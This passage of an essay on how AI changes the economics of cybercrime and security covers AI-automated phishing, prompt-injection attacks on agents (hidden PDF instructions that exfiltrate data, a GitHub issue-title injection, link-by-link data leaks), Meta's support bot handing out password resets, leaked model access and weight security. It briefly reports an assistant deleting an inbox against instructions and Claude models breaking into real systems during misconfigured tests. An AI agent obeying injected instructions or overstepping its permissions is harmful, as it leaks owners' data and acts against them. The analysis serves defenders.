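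The other is an attack tailored to each victim. Herley had listed spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person, among the attacks that could not be scaled up cheaply, because someone had to research every target. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports an experiment with 101 people. About 12 percent of the control group clicked on a link, compared with 54 percent of both the group sent messages by human experts and the group sent fully automated ones. The paper also estimates that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between the experts and the AI. But the automated messages, which took none of an expert's time, clearly drew more clicks than the control messages.

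AI also lowers the cost of reaching people in other languages. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute (UNICRI), reports that criminals can now translate their tricks and make them culturally believable to populations they had previously ignored. By June 2026, a security company had told Axios (*Phishing enters automation era*, 2026) that prominent criminal groups were automating phishing with generative AI.

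Tailoring can raise the gain as well as lower the cost. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A model found more than 600, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer mistakes, but it cost $60 to $100 rather than $1.50. A model also found evidence of an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025, but the researchers expected them to become profitable as prices fell.

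### The costs that remain

The $0.50 in the example might pay for a tailored message, but not for a break-in to a defended network. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median test run did, and only one network in 200 yielded any money, the attacker would need more than $33,600 from that network to make a profit. Many companies are worth that much to a criminal, but most households are not.

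**Choosing targets.** An attacker who pays $20 per target and makes $1,000 from each success needs one success in 50 to break even. Only one target in 200 pays, so the attacker has to find a visible trait about four times as common among paying targets as among the rest. This is much harder when good targets are rarer. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20, so the trait has to be 500 times as common. If the cost in the invented example falls to $0.50 per target, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000 and can attack everyone. Cheap labour removes the need to choose targets unless fewer than one in 2,000 pays.

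Herley suggests that defenders make real targets rarer by creating fake accounts that waste attackers' effort. In the invented example, the fakes would have to outnumber the real targets nine to one before the expected gain fell to $0.50. At the old price of $20, the attack lost money even without fakes.

Cheap attacks also attract more attackers. If ten criminals reach the same victims and share the $5, each receives $0.50 per target and only breaks even. Competition limits what criminals earn but doesn't protect the victims, who lose the same amount however many criminals share it.

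Lohn notes that more attacks also give defenders more chances to trace the people behind them. But an attack by AI may contain fewer clues about its human operators, and Lohn finds it unclear whether AI will make attackers easier or harder to identify. Criminals in countries that protect them already had little reason to fear arrest, and cheaper labour does not change that.

A criminal who gets into a bank account still has to cash out, which means moving the money somewhere the bank can't recover it. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit people known as money mules to receive the money and send it on in an irreversible form. Herley reports that a mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits how much thieves can take, however many passwords they steal. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*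 (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) similarly names cashing out, administration and customer management as barriers to growth for many criminal businesses. The study covered the online criminal underground and not organised crime groups or governments, which may have better ways to move money.

Some attacks avoid the banks. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* points out that cryptocurrency had already made it easier for criminals to collect money from victims. A blackmailer who demands cryptocurrency needs no mule, so the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues describe would largely escape this limit.

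Where criminals do depend on banks, fraud checks can still make an attack unprofitable, but they have to work better as attacks get cheaper. At $20 per target, the attack in the example loses money even if the bank stops nothing. At $0.50, the bank has to stop more than 90 percent of the thefts, and at $0.05 more than 99 percent.

Email filters can stop some of these attacks before the bank has to. In the spear-phishing study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails and never mistook a legitimate one for phishing. A filter that caught 97 percent of the attacker's messages would cut the expected gain per target from $5 to $0.15, less than the $0.50 cost of AI labour. If the bank then stopped 80 percent of the remaining thefts, and its checks failed independently of the filter, the gain would fall to $0.03, and the attack would lose money even if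 each target cost only $0.05.

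## AI agents as the weak part of a system

Suppose a hospital's email filter catches 97 percent of fraudulent messages. The other 3 percent reach a person, who may be suspicious enough to ignore them. If the hospital then has an AI agent answer its email, with access to the calendar, patient records and outgoing mail, the agent will read every message that gets past the filter and can act on what it reads. An outsider who could once only send the hospital an email may now be able to give orders to the agent, even though the hospital's other defences are as strong as before.

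### Instructions and data in one channel

An ordinary mail program keeps its code separate from the messages it displays, so it does not act on a message that reads "forward the patient list". A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the message as a single sequence of tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. This weakness is hard to remove because people use these models for their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language.

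Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately. In 2025 Willison saw no equally reliable remedy for language models.

The success of an attack on an AI agent seems to depend heavily on where the instruction comes from. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a public hacking competition, reports that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks that participants typed to the model directly. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make an agent take a forbidden action, which succeeded 36.8 percent of the time when hidden and 4.2 percent when typed directly.

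What an attacker gains depends on the agent's permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub could submit. In January 2026 an attacker submitted a report with an instruction in its title to install a piece of software. This gave the attacker a way in, but they also had to exploit several other flaws to get malicious code into an official update. Thousands of computers then installed an AI agent that their owners had not asked for.

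### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send information out.

When Notion, a program in which companies keep their documents, introduced AI agents in September 2025, the agents had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the researcher Abi Raghuram demonstrated. An employee asks the agent to summarise an innocent-looking PDF that contains hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The agent follows these instructions, opens the company's client list and collects the clients' names and what they pay. It then puts this information into a web address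 on the attacker's server and gives the address to its search tool. When the search tool contacts the server, the server records the address, which contains the client data.

The attacker did not need a password, because the employee was allowed to read the client list and summarise a PDF, and the agent used only permissions it had.

Removing any one of the three conditions would have stopped the theft, so the trifecta gives defenders something like Varian's best-shot rule. But removing the third condition means closing every route by which data can leave, so the weakest-link rule applies to that step. Salesforce, which makes sales software, let its agent's replies load images only from approved sites. One approved domain had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of addresses, but the list included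 Anthropic's own file storage, where an attacker could also have an account.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files, approve a payment or mislead its user.

### Why 99 percent is a failing grade

Companies sell filters that they advertise as catching, say, 95 percent of prompt injections. Willison (2025) argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that even "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1 percent that gets through.

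As with the repeated campaigns that Lohn describes, a small risk per attempt grows with the number of attempts. If each has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent:

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
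| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

Real attempts are not independent. Resending a message achieves nothing if a filter blocks it every time. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than this calculation predicts, and one who finds a message that works can send it to everyone who uses the same agent.

The 8.5 and 0.5 percent in the table are the highest and lowest success rates from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use online services, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and had to make the agent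 carry out a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, the goal was to make an assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts, and every model failed at least once. The success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By the same calculation, an attacker would need about 26 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success against Gemini and about 460 against Claude. More capable models were not reliably harder to mislead.

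These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to find out, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the rates also include attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they did submit, about 13 percent succeeded.

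Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of ideas. CAISI, the US government body that helped analyse the data, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks which worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Running two agents from different companies therefore gives less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

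Some later results are much better for defenders. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. Willison credits the laboratories' training with making these attacks much harder, but notes that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

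In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, tested the coding agent Claude Code in "auto mode", in which an automatic check decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. None of its 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models, but that result doesn't rule out a success rate high enough to help a persistent attacker. If the true rate were 0.4 percent, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, and an attacker with 500 attempts would have roughly an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Irarrázaval's 6,000 failures are stronger evidence by this measure, because they make any rate much above 0.05 percent unlikely, at least for the kind of people who took part.

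### Tolerances and redundancy

The Economist proposed in September 2025 that people who build with AI should think like engineers. Victorian engineers could not rely on the quality of their iron, so they made bridges stronger than necessary and added spare supports. Language models are also unreliable, and the article criticised AI developers for acting as if more training data and better prompts could fix every fault. Willison agrees with much of this but rejects it for security, because attackers deliberately look for the weakest part of a system.

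The Economist is right about accidents. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, told an AI assistant to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway, without any attacker involved. A limit on deletions per hour, or a backup, would have contained the damage even if the model were no more reliable. If an agent makes such a mistake in 1 percent of tasks, its owner can expect about five mistakes in 500 tasks and plan for them. But an attacker who succeeds at the same rate needs only one success in 500 attempts, and a hospital can't use a backup to make stolen patient records private again.

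Redundancy can still help against attackers who can make only a few attempts. If a second filter also misses 1 percent of attacks and fails independently of the first, an attacker's chance of success over 500 attempts falls from 99 percent to about 5 percent. Over 10,000 attempts, it rises to 63 percent. An attacker can easily send another 9,500 emails, although the hospital may notice them. The second filter also helps less if both filters tend to miss the same attacks.

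A familiar form of redundancy is to ask the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of these commands. It would still have let 11 percent through, but it is a far better check than a tired person, and Willison accepts that it improves on constant requests for approval.

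Engineering tolerances therefore suit damage that the owner can limit or reverse. The case for removing a condition is strongest when attackers can keep trying and a single success does irreversible damage. Willison's own advice for coding agents includes some tolerance. He recommends giving them only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief who gets the credentials gets little else.

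### Closing the way out

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest of the three conditions to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the requests that ChatGPT can make to outside computers. A hidden instruction may still enter the conversation and distort the answer, but ChatGPT has fewer ways to send information to the attacker. Fixed rules enforce the limits, so an attacker cannot persuade ChatGPT to make an exception.

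The mode makes the assistant less useful. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, described it as a worthwhile trade-off for people at elevated risk, but not meant for everyone. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

A restriction on Anthropic's Claude shows how a security fix can make an agent less useful. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This kept an attacker from having Claude write private information into a new address and visit it. But the researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out a name one letter at a time by choosing which link to follow, and in this way obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from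 following links on the pages it opens. This also kept honest users from having Claude follow those links, which is how people research almost anything online.

### Meta's support agent

In March 2026 Meta gave an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram the power to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers found they could ask the assistant to link someone else's Instagram account to their own email address. It then sent them what they needed to choose a new password. They briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June.

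The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta describes its counts as an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Willison, 2026) blames the decision to let a support bot complete a takeover at all, and adds that the attack hardly counts as prompt injection. The attackers hid nothing and simply asked. In both accounts, the agent had the authority to start a reset, and no working check prevented a stranger from getting the reset link.

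Some stronger protections elsewhere in the system did help. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, kept the attackers out, but a better password was useless because the attacker replaced it. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, initially reported that the attackers could bypass two-factor authentication, but Meta's letter contradicts this, and the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it.

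Adding the missing check would have been a better remedy than making the model more suspicious. A more suspicious model might have refused most of the requests, but attackers could have rephrased them and tried again. The check compares the address in the request with the address on file, so rephrasing the request doesn't change the result. Meta switched the tool off and promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back.

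### Exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can manage email, send messages and run programs. Its owner controls it through a web page that is meant to open only on that computer. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 of these pages reachable from the public internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). The security company SecurityScorecard soon counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that reported counts exceeded 500,000 by late March, and that more than 15,000 of these had a known flaw that let outsiders run commands on the machine.

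An exposed page does not mean that anyone broke in, and most of the pages that Censys found still required a secret token. Estimates of the share of installations with serious flaws also vary widely. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63 percent from the same company's research. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that intruders got in through OpenClaw.

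*Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) recorded 52 probes between 10 March and 13 April for files in which OpenClaw and other AI tools keep their secrets. The probes all appeared to come from a single internet address, so they don't suggest that many attackers were looking.

Researchers disagree about who was at fault. Censys points out that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default and that its instructions recommend a protected connection for remote use, which suggests the owners were at fault. SecurityScorecard's researchers partly blame unsafe default settings, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which would make the developers responsible too. In both accounts, the failures were in access settings and software with known flaws, not in the language model.

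Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who found hundreds of open control pages, told 404 Media (*Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*) that every flaw in his research had affected ordinary software for decades. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) found a similar pattern in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports about OpenClaw's security. The problems clustered around access control, exposure of sensitive data, various kinds of injection and unsafe execution of commands. The researchers did not test these user and developer reports as working attacks, but the reports suggest that a defender who worries only about prompt injection will miss much of the danger.

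An agent makes the old mistake of misconfiguring a control page more damaging. According to O'Reilly, an intruder who reaches such a page can read every credential the agent uses and months of private messages, and can alter what the owner sees. Strong passwords on the owner's email and messaging accounts do not help, because the agent already has access to them. Training the model to resist hidden instructions does not help either, because the intruder controls the agent directly. A login on the control page would have kept many intruders out. Running the agent on an isolated machine, with access to only a few accounts, would have limited what the remaining intruders could take.

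### When luck looks like safety

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation breaks its own safety rules, gets away with it and comes to treat the breach as normal. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies now do the same with AI agents by letting unreliable output trigger consequential actions and then reducing human oversight because "it worked last time".

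The error is to treat ordinary use as a test of security. If the hospital's agent handles 100,000 genuine emails without incident, the hospital learns a good deal about how it treats genuine emails but nothing about how it treats hostile ones. Irarrázaval's 6,000 failed attacks are better evidence about security because people were trying to break in. A clean record is still good evidence that few attackers have tried so far, which is useful when deciding how much to spend on security, but it is no longer a reliable guide once the agent becomes worth attacking.

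In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to these attacks, and worried that people would not take the risk seriously until somebody did (Willison, 2025, *Why AI systems might never be secure*). Willison later predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, and wrote in August 2026 of wanting to be proved wrong.

A period without reported attacks may also mean that nobody has noticed them. Attackers were able to misuse Meta's support agent for 44 days before the company found out. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no hint of it.

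## Contractors, rival laboratories and open models as weak parts

Meta owned the support agent that attackers misused, so Meta could switch it off. But the weak part often belongs to another organisation. An AI laboratory shares its models with contractors, testers and early customers, and its rivals build similar models under their own rules. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to one of Anthropic's most closely guarded models through a contractor.

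### The Mythos access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission, as The Next Web recounts in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

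Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

The rest comes from an unnamed person and documents that reporters saw. From these sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which make the access hard to doubt, but a demonstration two weeks later cannot prove when it began.

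The group reportedly guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic named its other models' addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that clues to Anthropic's practices came from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. According to The Decoder, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's login. If these accounts are right, the group did not need to find a software flaw. The source said that the group used Mythos to build simple websites, not for attacks, and that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

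David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him, since a leak from 3,000 people is about 95 percent likely even if each person independently has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, which the evidence does not establish. The group included a contractor, and its success does not show that a foreign government found a similar route.

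### Other failures through suppliers

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to attack Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got into internal systems in less than 12 hours by exploiting flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from another company. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff chat messages.

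Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the attackers did what the weakest-link argument predicts, giving up on the strong part and going in through a weaker one. But Anthropic said that Cathedral never touched the company's most valuable property, its models' parameters and its customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules.

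Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos considered the findings serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though every company struggles with outside programs that connect to its systems.

A contractor can also be the weak part that causes a breach when nobody is attacking the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. One outside contractor had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The models were running without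 their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

### What it takes to protect a model's weights

The people who gained access to Mythos could use it but had no copy, so Anthropic could still shut them out. A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can use the model as freely as an open-weight one. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that such a thief then needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief avoids the cost of training, which reportedly came to $78 million for GPT-4.

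RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-factor login, regular software updates | None specified |
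| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, checks on suppliers' security | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

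Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the laboratory time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some found them very useful, while others found them ineffective or too disruptive to legitimate work.

As with the hospital's defences, several layers protect each route to the weights, but the attacker still chooses the route. RAND found that extra protection against malicious code does not make up for gaps in protection against bribery or physical intrusion. A second copy of the weights on a less secure machine can undo the protection around the first. For the same reason, SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the laboratory's own, a condition the contractor in the Mythos case seems not to have met.

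In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Parts of it needed technology that did not yet exist, and RAND expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where laboratories stand

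*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident, puts the leading laboratories at roughly SL3. It notes that Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but it used network controls, while SL4 requires the limit to be enforced in hardware. On this account, the laboratories could probably keep their weights from criminals but not from a determined government.

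The essay also lists lapses that would be embarrassing at any level. In March 2026 a configuration error revealed Mythos before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Neither mistake exposed any model weights, but both are evidence of carelessness elsewhere in the company, which matters if an intruder can reach the weights from those other areas.

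An intruder may get what they need by stealing a laboratory's methods instead of its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learned two years' worth of them could therefore reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

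These methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A limit on outgoing data does not stop people from sharing them in conversation. The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows research, and the researchers expect the top levels of protection to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent levels for weights. Cathedral's intrusion therefore looks more serious, because the chat messages it reached included discussions of advanced models.

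### What the least careful developer decides

If several laboratories have similar models, an attacker can steal from whichever protects its model least, so the others' security does little to limit what attackers can obtain. This applies the weakest-link argument to a whole industry, but the argument needs correcting because laboratories differ in which models they hold as well as in how well they protect them.

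Suppose laboratory A has a model that can complete 20-hour hacking tasks and protects it at SL4. Laboratory B has a 16-hour model at SL3, and laboratory C has a 5-hour model at SL1. A criminal syndicate can steal only C's model. A state group that can defeat SL3 but not SL4 can also steal B's model, so C's weak security gives it no extra capability. If C then trains an 18-hour model without improving its security, C becomes the weak part for both attackers.

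An attacker can therefore obtain the most capable model whose protection they can defeat. The least careful developer sets that limit only when its model is capable enough to matter, so a small laboratory with poor security deserves little attention until its models catch up, and should then become a high priority.

Carelessness at one laboratory can also lower security at others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models it discusses, although assuring safety would require SL5. Even so, the paper argues that a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less safe rivals would be rushing ahead. The hospital in Varian's model lowers its effort because any extra would be wasted. A laboratory also worries that extra security slows its research and lets a less careful rival take the lead.

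People sometimes confuse this argument with the *unilateralist's curse*, which the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in 2016. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing something dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, even though all five are equally careful.

The curse requires no attacker and affects well-meaning people who have to judge whether a release would do more good than harm. Everyone's judgement contains some error, and the release goes ahead even if only the most optimistic person approves it. If a sixth developer joins who is as careful as the first five, the weakest-link model predicts no change, but the chance of a dangerous release rises to 47 percent.

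The remedies differ too. A laboratory that leaves its weights unprotected should improve its security. Under the unilateralist's curse, no developer stands out as the weak part, and halving the risk at any one of the five lowers the total only from 41 to 38 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend giving weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. If release required a majority vote, at least three developers would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of a dangerous release would fall below 1 percent. These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, and a vote would not help if all five relied on the same misleading safety test.

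### Open-weight models

Attackers don't need to steal a model whose weights its developer has published. However well other laboratories protect their models, attackers have at least the best open-weight model, so security at a closed laboratory can protect only its lead over that model.

The best closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. This estimate covers general ability, and the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an open-weight model three months behind the best closed model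 can complete tasks about 60 percent as long. A model eight months behind can complete tasks 25 percent as long.

A short lag makes theft less valuable to an ordinary criminal, who can wait and download something similar for free. Theft can still do harm, because a model can find the most unrepaired flaws in the months just after it appears, and a government may want it for exactly those months.

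A developer can also try to publish a model that is less useful for hacking. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

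This is probably because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. On this test, a few months of ordinary progress added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with suitable training data can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The removal still makes misuse somewhat harder, especially for people who lack the skill to retrain a model.

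### What a head start buys

Supporters of restricted access can accept all this and still argue that a lead of a few months is useful. If the makers of important software get a powerful model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them. Project Glasswing put this into practice by giving access to 11 named partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

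The programme's head start led to repairs within weeks. On the day Bloomberg reported the unauthorised access, Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic had also used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These results do not show how many attacks the head start prevented, which depends on how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

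The unauthorised access weakened the programme but did not ruin it. A few curious people having access to Mythos is much less dangerous than every criminal having it, so a restriction can be worthwhile even if a few people get around it. The weakest-link model fits badly here, because the damage depends on who gets in and how many do. It fits stolen weights better, since a single thief can publish them for everyone.

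A head start gives software makers time to find and fix a flaw, but it does not give users time to install the fix. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from the discovery of a vulnerability to a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If half of the remaining users install a fix each week, about 96 percent are still exposed after 10 hours. Browsers can update themselves quickly, but the hospital's booking program may not be updated until a technician visits.

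The firm that makes the booking program was not a Glasswing partner either. Restricted access first helps the companies a laboratory chooses, which already tend to have good security teams. When a similar model becomes public, the small firm and its attackers will get it at the same time, and the attackers may be quicker to use it.

The National Academies' consultation found that limits on access to AI models are unlikely to last, which is a reason not to rely on them permanently. They could still help for a few months if defenders can repair their systems before another laboratory releases an equally capable model or somebody publishes one openly. That seems plausible for a browser with a large security team, but much less so for hospital software that nobody has examined for years.

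### Restriction or higher minimum standards

A company can restrict access to its own model without waiting for its rivals or for a law. The benefit ends when another developer offers an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. A minimum standard takes longer to agree on, but it can reach the developers that would otherwise do the least.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that leading laboratories jointly commit to stronger security, starting with their riskiest internal models. These include versions without safeguards, which researchers use for testing, and versions with extra training in dangerous skills. The laboratories would protect these models against at least the state groups that SL4 is meant to stop. Because the commitment would be joint, a laboratory that kept it would fall less far behind its rivals. Starting with a few models would also cost less than moving a whole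 company to SL4 at once.

A shared standard works well against theft if it covers every laboratory with a model worth stealing. If one such laboratory refuses to join, attackers can target it instead. The others' protection is then less useful, but it still has value because their models may be better than the one attackers can get. A standard for protecting weights also does nothing about developers that publish them. Limiting publication would require a separate agreement on which models are too dangerous to release, and the unilateralist's curse applies to those release decisions.

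Minimum standards for the organisations under attack do not depend on any such agreement. If the hospital's supplier has to repair known flaws promptly and the hospital has to install the repairs, both are safer whether an attacker's model is stolen, rented or free to download. These standards also make restriction more useful, because a few months' head start protects only the systems whose owners use the time to fix them. However, the small firm that maintains the booking program may not be able to afford the work, so the hospital or the government might have to pay for some of it.

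## The case that people underestimate AI attackers

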